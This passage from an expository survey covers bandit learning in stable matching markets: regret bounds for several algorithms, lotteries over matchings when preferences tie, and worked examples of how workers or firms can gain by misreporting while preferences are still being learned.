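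Wang and Li found a method that matches this limit, up to a constant factor, when all firms rank the workers the same way. The top worker learns as if she were alone. Each other worker learns among the firms that no higher-ranked worker is currently trying. The gain is large when there are many more firms than workers. With 10 workers, 1,000 firms and a gap of 0.1, K/D² is 100,000, while N/D² + K/D is 11,000.

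| Method | Benchmark | Order of the regret bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | best stable partner | K ln T/D² | a platform that knows D and T |
| Upper confidence bounds | worst stable partner | NK ln T/D² | a platform |
| Kong and Li | best stable partner | K ln T/D² | workers who know T and see who works where |
| Wang and Li | the only stable partner | N ln T/D² + K ln T/D | firms that all rank workers alike |

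The definition of D differs slightly from row to row, so the bounds are only roughly comparable.

Regret also depends on who gives up a job while somebody else explores. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that must give every worker a job in every round. All firms rank the workers in the same known order. A worker needs to try every firm except those matched with higher-ranked workers in the stable matching. For each firm she needs to compare with her stable partner, the platform must schedule at least about (2/gap²) × ln T rounds in the long run.

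In one of their examples, every firm ranks w1 first, w2 second and w3 third, and the workers' average rewards are:

| Worker | At f1 | At f2 | At f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| w3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

The stable matching pairs each worker with the firm of the same number. The platform must test w1 at f2 and w2 at f3 for 200 ln T rounds each, and w1 at f3 for 2 ln T rounds. Worker w3 needs no tests because she takes whatever firm is left.

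If the platform runs the two long tests at the same time, only f1 is left for w3, and it is worth nothing to her. If it runs them separately, w2 goes to f1 while w1 tries f2, and w3 goes to f2, which she likes almost as much as f3, while w2 tries f3. The workers' regrets, in multiples of ln T, are:

| Schedule | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both long tests at the same time | 22 | 20 | 202 |
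| One long test after the other | 22 | 222 | 2.02 |

The total is nearly the same under both schedules, at 244 and about 246, so the choice of schedule mostly determines whether w2 or w3 bears the regret. A bound on each worker's separate regret doesn't determine which schedule to choose.

Finding the right matching quickly sometimes matters more than the rewards during the trial period, for example if workers and firms then sign long contracts. Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, calculate how many samples this requires when there is only one stable matching, and find that many of the workers' comparisons don't matter.

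In the market where immediate acceptance went wrong, the only stable matching pairs w1 with f2, w2 with f3 and w3 with f1. Firms f1 and f2 have their first choices, and the only worker f3 would rather have is w1. Learning that w1 prefers f2 to f3 is therefore enough to confirm that the matching is stable. When only the workers are learning, Pagare and colleagues' method comes as close as possible to the minimum number of samples as the permitted chance of error goes to zero.

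Letting the firms propose can even help, since their rankings contain no errors. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which both workers truly prefer f1 to f2, f1 prefers w1, and f2 prefers w2. The only stable matching puts w1 at f1 and w2 at f2. If w1 wrongly lists f2 first, the worker-proposing procedure sends each worker to the wrong firm. If the firms propose, each worker gets one offer, from the right firm, and accepts it.

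Hosseini and colleagues study a class of markets that each have only one stable matching, including those where all firms rank workers alike. They prove that in these markets, whatever errors workers make in their lists, firm-proposing deferred acceptance finds the stable matching whenever the worker-proposing version does. In a market with several stable matchings, however, the firm-proposing version gives workers their worst stable partners when the lists are correct.

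Logarithmic regret is not always possible. *Adaptive Bandit Algorithms for Contextual Matching Markets* (2026) considers markets in which the value of a match depends on circumstances that change from round to round, and proves that no method can keep every worker's regret below the order of T^(2/3) in all such markets. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while ln T is about 14. When firms are also learning their preferences, *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (2025) achieves logarithmic regret, but only against the worst stable partner.

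In all these models, a round of work immediately gives a worker useful information about a firm. In a real job she may need months to get that information, and she and the firm may change in the meantime. *Learn to Match* (Zong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with interviews, gradual learning on the job, resignations and dismissals. It compares a method based on explore-then-commit with reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and error to earn more reward. The reinforcement learners earned higher total rewards and had lower regret, but their beliefs about one another led to larger losses because they did not coordinate their exploration.

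### When a worker likes two firms equally

The bounds above become useless when a worker is indifferent between two firms, because D is then zero and no number of samples will show which firm is better. With ties, there may also be no stable matching that is best for every worker, as an earlier section explained. *Stable Matching with Ties* (Lin, Merlis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three workers and two firms, both of which rank w1 first, w2 second and w3 third. Worker w1 values both firms at 1. Worker w2 values f1 at 1 and won't work at f2, while w3 values f2 at 1 and won't work at f1.

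If w1 takes f1, w3 gets f2 and w2 has no job. If w1 takes f2, w2 gets f1 and w3 has no job. Both matchings are stable, since w1 has no reason to move. Each worker can get a job worth 1 in some stable matching, but no matching gives jobs to all three.

An office could draw lots between matchings or rotate through them. A worker's best stable value is the most she gets in any stable matching. Lin and colleagues ask what share of that value the lottery or rotation can guarantee every worker on average.

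If the office uses only stable matchings, the share can be tiny. Suppose there are 100 workers and 51 firms, and all firms rank the workers in the same order. Each of the top 50 workers equally likes a firm of her own and a spare firm that all 50 like. Each of the other 50 workers wants only one firm, the own firm of one of the top workers. In a stable matching, all the top workers have jobs, and at most one of them is at the spare firm, so at most one of the other 50 workers has a job. However the office draws lots, at least one of those 50 has at most a 2% chance of a job. With N workers, the same construction gives a share of at most 2/N.

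Unstable matchings can do much better here. If the office gives the 50 contested firms to the top workers on one day and to the others on the next, each worker gets half of her best stable value on average. The second day's matching is unstable because the top workers have no jobs and the firms prefer them to the workers they have.

No scheme can guarantee workers a fixed share of their best stable value in every market, though. Lin and colleagues combine copies of the small example into larger markets in which every worker has a best stable value of 1, but the number of workers grows faster than the number of firms. One of these markets has 6,144 workers and 1,024 firms, so the workers get at most a sixth of their best stable value on average. In general, the share that a scheme can guarantee everyone falls in proportion to 1/log N.

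Lin and colleagues also found a method that achieves this order. It makes m copies of each firm, which we can think of as the firm's jobs on m different days.

1. Each worker ranks all the copies. Copies of a firm she values more come first, and among firms she values equally, earlier days come first.
2. The office runs worker-proposing deferred acceptance on these strict lists, so that each worker gets at most one firm on one day.
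3. The office picks one of the m days at random and uses that day's matching, or rotates through the days.

In the two-day example, w1 lists f1 on day 1 as her first choice. She gets it, w2 gets f1 on day 2, and w3 gets f2 on day 1. Each worker has a job half the time. Firm f2 is idle on day 2, so the office can also assign w3 to f2 that day without making anyone worse off.

If m is greater than 1 + log₂ N, every worker's job is worth at least her best stable value, so she gets at least 1/m of that value on average. For 100 workers, eight days are enough to guarantee each worker an average of at least one eighth of her best stable value, compared with the 2% above.

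The proof shows that a worse result would require too many workers. Suppose some worker w would do better at firm f, her match in a stable matching M, than in the job the method gives her.

1. Since she didn't get f on the last day, day m, f must have another worker that day whom it prefers to her. Call this worker v.
2. In M, v must have a firm g that she likes at least as much as f, because otherwise she and f would block M.
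3. She would rather have had g on any earlier day than her own job on day m. So on each of the m − 1 earlier days, g must have a worker whom it prefers to her.
4. The same reasoning applies to each of those workers, and leads to different people each time. A worker with a job on day 1 accounts for one person, herself. One on day 2 accounts for two people, one on day 3 for four, and one on day m for 2^(m−1).

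With eight days, there would have to be at least 128 workers, but there are only 100.

Each day's matching is stable among the workers and firms matched that day, but an unmatched worker may still form a blocking pair with a firm.

Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for workers under this method. To prove this, Lin and colleagues suppose that a worker can rank the copies in any order, which the method doesn't allow. The office runs ordinary worker-proposing deferred acceptance on strict lists, so Dubins and Freedman's theorem implies that if she submits the list made from her true values, no other list would have gotten her a copy ranked higher on it. That list ranks every copy of a better firm above every copy of a worse one, so no lie can get her a more valuable job. Since each day has the same chance of 1/m, no lie can raise her average reward. The proof covers the method before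 the office fills idle days.

When workers are still learning their preferences, Lin and colleagues combine this method with a limited period of exploration, in which the platform rotates the workers through the firms. If every worker's top N firms become clearly distinguishable, the platform runs ordinary deferred acceptance. Otherwise it treats the remaining close comparisons as possible ties and uses the lottery. In that case, Lin and colleagues measure regret against the guaranteed share of each worker's best stable value, because with ties the platform can't promise all of them the full value.

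If the time limit is short, the platform may mistake a small but real difference for a tie, and workers then get only a share of what they could have had. If it is long, the platform wastes rounds in markets where the tie is real. Lin and colleagues prove that no method avoids this trade-off. Their proof uses two markets with four workers and four firms that differ only in how much the top-ranked worker likes one firm. Her preference affects how well the other three workers can do, and they lose out while she learns it.

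## Is honest reporting still best while preferences are being learned?

The theorem that no worker gains from a false list assumes that everyone else's lists stay the same whichever list she submits. In a repeated market, the list she submits today affects where the others work, and so what they learn and report tomorrow. A false list that gains her nothing today can therefore benefit her later.

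The market in which workers got stuck when they ranked firms by upper confidence bounds shows how:

| Worker | True list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f3, f1, f2 | f3 | w3, w1, w2 |

Suppose w1 and w2 know their preferences, but w3 has hardly tried f1 and wrongly lists it first. If w1 is honest, she gets f2. Worker w3 works at f3 and learns nothing about f1, so the same thing happens in the next round. Now suppose w1 submits the false list f3, f1, f2:

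| w3's current list | If w1 is honest | If w1 lists f3, f1, f2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1, f3, f2 (wrong) | w1 gets f2, w3 works at f3 | w1 gets f3, w3 works at f1 |
| f3, f1, f2 (right) | w1 gets f1, w3 works at f3 | w1 gets f1, w3 works at f3 |

The lie doesn't get w1 a better firm in that round in either case, as the theorem requires. But in the first case, w1 takes her worst job so that w3 gets a round at f1, and after enough of these rounds w3 learns that she prefers f3. From then on, f3 rejects w1 in favour of w3, and w1 gets f1, her first choice.

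The lie is risky unless w1 knows the market well. If w3 truly preferred f1 to f3, w1 would stay at f3 for as long as she kept lying.

### What an honest list is

A worker who is still learning her preferences doesn't know her true list, so researchers call her honest if she reports the ranking her learning method produces. Explore-then-commit ranks firms by her average reward from each, while confidence-bound ranking uses a score that adds a bonus for firms she has seldom tried.

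These two orders can differ a lot. Suppose that after 1,000 rounds a worker has averaged 0.8 in 400 rounds at f1 and 0.7 in ten rounds at f2. With the bonus, f1 scores about 0.96 and f2 about 1.72, so the "honest" list puts f2 first even though her best guess is that f1 is better. If she always submitted her best guess, she would depart from the method. Honesty here therefore means following the method, and the incentive question is whether one worker could do better by following a different one.

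### When the platform decides what everyone tries

Under explore-then-commit, a worker can manipulate very little, because only the list she reports after exploration counts. By then the other workers have collected their samples, which her reports could not have changed. As Liu and colleagues point out, the classic theorem then applies to the final list.

The theorem also holds when a worker has only estimates of the firms' values. Her list can't change her menu of available firms, so if she ranks firms by her best estimates, she gets the firm on the menu with the highest expected reward.

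Her average reward is her best estimate only if she has no other information. A worker who knew something about f1 before exploring should take that into account. If workers have similar tastes, f1 may be available to her because the others tried it and disliked it. Her own average would then overstate the value of f1 in exactly the situations in which she could get it. The model of Liu and colleagues avoids this problem because each worker has her own fixed average reward at each firm, and nobody draws conclusions from what others do.

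### A limit on what one worker can gain

Under confidence-bound ranking, workers' lists determine which firms they sample, so the classic theorem no longer guarantees that honest reporting is best. Liu and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If all the other workers follow the method, the number of rounds a worker can spend at firms she prefers to her best stable partner grows at most logarithmically with the total number of rounds, whatever lists she submits.

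In the first example, w2's only stable partner is f3, but she would rather have f1. She can get f1 in a round where w3 overrates f3 and lists it first. But w3 then works at f3 and gets another sample of it, so she soon corrects her estimate.

The general proof shows that this always happens. Suppose the deviating worker, w, gets a firm in some round that she prefers to her best stable partner.

1. The matching in that round can't be truly stable. Some blocking pair must also involve a worker other than w. This follows from the earlier proof that workers can't all gain by lying together. That proof showed that if some workers prefer a matching to the worker-optimal stable one, a worker who doesn't prefer it blocks it with some firm.
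2. Call this other worker v and the firm f. She follows the method, so the earlier argument about regret against the worst stable partner applies to her. She must be overrating her current firm compared with f, and each such round gives her another sample of it. If the true gap between the two firms is d, this can happen in at most 5 + 6 ln T/d² rounds on average over T rounds.

Liu and colleagues prove the first step differently. If every blocking pair involved w, repairing them one at a time would never leave her with a worse firm than she started with, so the matching would never become stable. But Abeledo and Rothblum proved that some sequence of such repairs always leads to a stable matching.

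With three workers and three firms, and a gap of 0.2 between neighbouring firms on every list, the formula limits w to about 7,800 such rounds out of 100,000, or almost 8%. The limit rises to about 10,900 over ten million rounds, but that is only about 0.1% of them.

If there is only one stable matching, an honest worker's regret against her stable partner grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and a dishonest worker can do better than she would with that partner by at most a logarithmic amount. A worker's average gain per round from lying therefore shrinks towards zero.

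If there are several stable matchings, an honest worker may end up with her worst stable partner. The limit doesn't rule out that she could get her best one by lying. Liu and colleagues leave open whether lying could get a worker a much better partner than her worst stable one.

In the market at the start of this section, she can. Suppose w1 submits f3, f1, f2 in every round. She then fails to get f1 only if w2 lists f1 above f2 or w3 lists f1 above f3. Whoever makes this mistake gets f1, and so receives another sample of the firm she overrated. If, for example, the gap is 1 for w2 and 0.05 for w3, the formula gives at most about 74 such rounds for w2 and 27,600 for w3 over 100,000 rounds.

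With these gaps, w1 gets her first choice in at least 72% of the rounds on average, and this share approaches 100% as the market runs longer. If the jobs at f1, f2 and f3 are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, she earns at least 2.4 per round by lying, compared with 2 if she is honest and stuck at f2. Her total gain over what she would earn with her worst stable partner grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

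### Tricking a rival when there is no platform

When workers apply directly to firms, a worker can gain by lying even if there is only one stable matching. *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) studies a method for such markets in which workers try to avoid applications that would be rejected. After each round, everyone sees which worker each firm hired. In the next round, a worker ignores every firm that has just hired somebody it prefers to her, and applies to the highest-scoring firm among the rest. With a small probability she instead repeats her last application, because otherwise the workers could go through the same cycle of applications forever.

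If all firms rank the workers the same way, a single worker who deviates again gains only logarithmically. She can get a firm she prefers to her stable partner only when a higher-ranked worker stays away from it. Her actions don't affect higher-ranked workers, because every firm would choose them over her. She therefore has to wait for them to make mistakes, and they make fewer as they learn.

If the firms rank workers differently, a worker can create the opportunity herself. The researchers prove this with the following market:

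| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f3, f2 | f1 | w2, w1, w3 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w3, w2, w1 |
| w3 | f1, f3, f2 | f3 | w3, w1, w2 |

The only stable matching pairs each worker with the firm of the same number. Worker w3 would rather have f1, but f1 ranks her last. She can get it by repeating three steps:

| Round | w3 applies to | What the others do |
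|---|---|---|
| 1 | f2, her last choice, which ranks her first | w2 sees that f2 has hired w3 |
| 2 | f3 | w2 avoids f2 and applies to f1, which hires her |
| 3 | f1 | w1 avoids f1 because it has just hired w2; w2 goes back to f2 |

In the third round, w3 is the only applicant at f1, so she gets the job. The trick fails if w1 or w2 repeats an earlier application at the wrong moment. Worker w3 also has to leave f3 free in some of the second rounds. Otherwise w2 might never get to try f3, and might keep applying there instead of to f1. In the proof, w3 leaves f3 free by sometimes staying at f2 for a second round, with the same small probability that the others use.

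If this probability is 10%, the trick succeeds in at least 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the three-round cycles once w2 has learned her preferences. Suppose the jobs at f1, f3 and f2 are worth 10, 2 and 1 to w3. In the long run, she then gets about 2 per round by reporting honestly and at least 3.1 by using the trick. The trick might not help her if she liked f1 only slightly better than f3, because she has to spend at least a third of her time at her last choice.

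If a platform ran deferred acceptance, w3 couldn't do this, because worker w1 would list f1 every time and f1 would choose her over w3. Without the platform, w1 doesn't apply to f1 because she assumes it will make the same choice as in the last round. More experience of the jobs doesn't protect her, since she already knows she likes f1 best. Liu and colleagues leave open whether another method for markets without a platform could keep regret low and also remove the incentive to deviate.

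### Learning one step of deferred acceptance at a time

Economists call a method *incentive compatible* if participants have no reason to depart from it. Kong and Li's 2023 method, in which workers explore until all of them are ready for deferred acceptance, lacks this property. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (Kong and Li, 2024) explains that a worker can keep the exploration going by never saying that she is ready.

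The market where immediate acceptance went wrong makes a good test:

| Worker | Preference list | Firm | Preference list |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | f1, f2, f3 | f1 | w3, w2, w1 |
| w2 | f1, f2, f3 | f2 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w3 | f2, f1, f3 | f3 | w1, w2, w3 |

The only stable matching gives w2 her last choice. If the jobs are worth 10, 8 and 1 to her, she gets 1 per round from that matching but an average of about 6.3 from rotating through all three firms. If she never reports that she is ready, the rotation never ends, and the others never settle with their stable partners.

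Kong and Li's remedy is to build the learning into deferred acceptance, so that nobody has to wait for everyone else. When each firm has one position, it works like this:

1. Every worker starts with all the firms available to her and rotates through them.
2. When she is nearly certain which available firm she likes best, she reports it to the platform and stays there.
3. If several workers have reported the same firm, it keeps the one it prefers. The others cross it off and rotate through the firms they have left.
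4. A worker who is still exploring also crosses off a firm once somebody whom it prefers to her has reported it.

When every worker follows the method, each worker's regret against her best stable partner still grows only logarithmically, but the bound is roughly N² times as large as for the 2023 method, where N is the number of workers. Kong and Li also prove that if all the others follow the method, no worker can get a better *final* match by misreporting her favourite firm.

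The proof is short and considers two kinds of lie. A worker who reports the wrong favourite is in effect submitting a false list, which doesn't help her under deferred acceptance. If she pretends not to know her favourite yet, she is in effect joining the procedure late, which doesn't help either because the order in which workers propose doesn't change the final matching.

The proof doesn't cover how a lie affects what the others learn, but this gap is easy to fill for the final firm. A lie can change when the others get their samples, but an honest worker reports a firm only when the whole range of plausible averages for it lies above the ranges for the other firms. With three workers, three firms and 100,000 rounds, the probability that any of these ranges is ever wrong is at most about 0.02%, according to Kong and Li's bound. A lie can therefore delay the others' reports, but it is very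 unlikely to make them false.

The theorem guarantees much less about total reward. Suppose w2 again never reports a favourite. Worker w1 reports f1 and settles there, and w3 does the same with f2. Firms f1 and f2 each prefer w2 to the worker they have, so she doesn't have to cross either off. She keeps rotating through all three firms, and each time she visits f1 or f2 she takes the job for that round.

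w2 again averages about 6.3 per round instead of 1. If w1 and w3 also value their first and second choices at 10 and 8, each of them averages about 6.7 per round instead of the 8 she would get in the stable matching. If w2 reports her favourite shortly before the market closes, she ends up at f3, as the theorem implies, but until then she has averaged over 5 more per round than she would have earned at f3.

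A deadline for reporting would limit this trick, but it could also hurt honest workers. The platform doesn't see the rewards, so it can't tell a worker who is stalling from one who needs thousands of rounds to compare two similar firms.

### Learning from interviews

So far a worker could learn about a firm only by working there, so others could interfere with her learning. *Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds interviews, which let her learn about a firm without working there. In each round, a worker interviews with a few firms. Each interview gives the worker and the firm noisy impressions of each other, but no reward. She then applies to one of the firms she has interviewed with. The firm hires the applicant it likes best or leaves its position open. Firms may also have to learn their preferences.

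When a central office assigns the interviews, two per worker per round are enough to keep total regret below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. One interview is with the firm the worker will apply to, and the other is with a firm chosen by rotation. After t rounds with m firms, she has therefore interviewed each firm at least about t/m times, wherever she has been working. The probability that she still ranks two firms in the wrong order falls exponentially with t, so the expected number of rounds with that mistake stays finite even if the market runs forever. With three firms and a gap of 0.1, Mirfakhar and colleagues' bound on that number is about 2,400 for each pair of firms.

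This also helps with honesty. The office runs worker-proposing deferred acceptance on everyone's current estimates in every round, and the rotation doesn't depend on what anyone reports. The lie at the start of this section would be pointless here, because w3 would learn about f1 from interviews whatever w1 did. After a limited number of rounds, the other workers' and the firms' estimates are almost always in the right order. Whenever they are, the classic theorem applies, and a worker who knows her own order can't do better in that round by lying than by reporting it truthfully. If only one worker lies, her total gain therefore also has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the market runs, even when there are several stable matchings.

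### Why a firm may leave its position open

Without a central office, a firm that is still learning its preferences may need to turn away all its applicants. Suppose both workers prefer f1 to f2, f1 truly prefers w1, and f2 truly prefers w2. The only stable matching pairs w1 with f1 and w2 with f2. At first f1 wrongly thinks w2 is better, so it hires her and rejects w1, who goes to f2.

Later f1 discovers its mistake, but w1 doesn't know this, so she has no reason to apply again. If f1 always hires somebody, the workers stay where they are. If it instead leaves its position open for one round, everyone sees the vacancy. Worker w2, whom f1 has just rejected, applies to f2, which prefers her to w1. Then w1 goes back to f1.

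Mirfakhar and colleagues turn this into a rule under which a firm rejects all its applicants if it now thinks that someone it has turned down since its last vacancy is better than the best of them. They prove that this rule keeps regret below a bound that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, even if workers see only which firms are vacant. But this result measures regret against each worker's worst stable partner, whereas the benchmark with a central office is her best one.

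Mirfakhar and colleagues also report that these rules are incentive compatible for both sides if there is only one stable matching, but not in general if there are several. However, they use the term in an unusual way. They call a rule incentive compatible for the workers if the market reaches the worker-optimal stable matching when everyone follows the rules, and for the firms if it reaches the firm-optimal one. This definition doesn't compare what a participant gets by following the rule with what she gets by breaking it.

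If a market has only one stable matching, the definition holds whenever the market reaches a stable matching, because that matching is the best stable one for both sides. If the market has several, the worker-optimal and firm-optimal matchings differ, so no method can satisfy the definition for both sides at once.

A worker can gain by breaking a rule that meets this definition. In one version of the method, the workers run deferred acceptance among themselves for 3n² rounds, where n is the number of workers, and then keep the resulting jobs. If a worker's estimates later change, she applies nowhere for one round. The others see the unexpected vacancy and restart the procedure.

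If everyone in the last three-worker market above has already learned their preferences and firms always hire, the procedure lasts 27 rounds. Worker w2 gets f1 for the first two rounds, no job for the next two, and f3 for the remaining 23. If she then stays out for one round to restart the procedure, and does this every time, she earns 10 + 10 + 23 = 43 in each 28-round cycle, or about 1.5 per round, compared with 1 if she had kept her job at f3.

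Mirfakhar and colleagues argue that when there is only one stable matching, deviations can affect only the period before the market settles. But w2's restarts keep the market from ever settling.

### Firms that know how workers learn

Firms can gain by misreporting when workers know their preferences, and workers' uncertainty doesn't prevent this. Under explore-then-commit, for instance, f1 in the first example can still get w1 by listing only her, provided that the workers' final lists are correct.

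If firms know how the workers learn, they may be able to steer the whole market. Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024), in *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, study a market in which neither side knows its preferences at the start. The workers follow a trial-and-error rule similar to the one in the previous section. If the firms also follow a simple one, the market is very likely to be in *some* stable matching at any sufficiently late round.

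Shah and colleagues then let the firms exploit their knowledge of the workers' rule. They prove that the firms have another policy that leads to the firm-optimal stable matching with a probability as close to 100% as desired. Each firm uses only its own past applicants, decisions and rewards, without knowing the workers' preferences or seeing what happens at other firms. In a one-time match, by contrast, a firm needs to know a lot about the other lists to choose where to truncate its own.

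The theorem assumes all the firms adopt the policy, so it doesn't show that a single firm would gain by adopting it alone. It also doesn't establish how long the workers would take to reach that matching, and it assumes they keep following their simple rule while the firms exploit it.

In all these models, each job has a fixed average value to each worker, so a firm can refuse a worker but can't change her opinion of the job. In real interviews it may be able to do both because, as Bailey points out, the meeting in which an applicant learns her preferences also gives the firm a chance to shape them. If a firm deliberately makes a bad impression, the worker can follow her learning method perfectly and still report the ranking that the firm wanted her to have.
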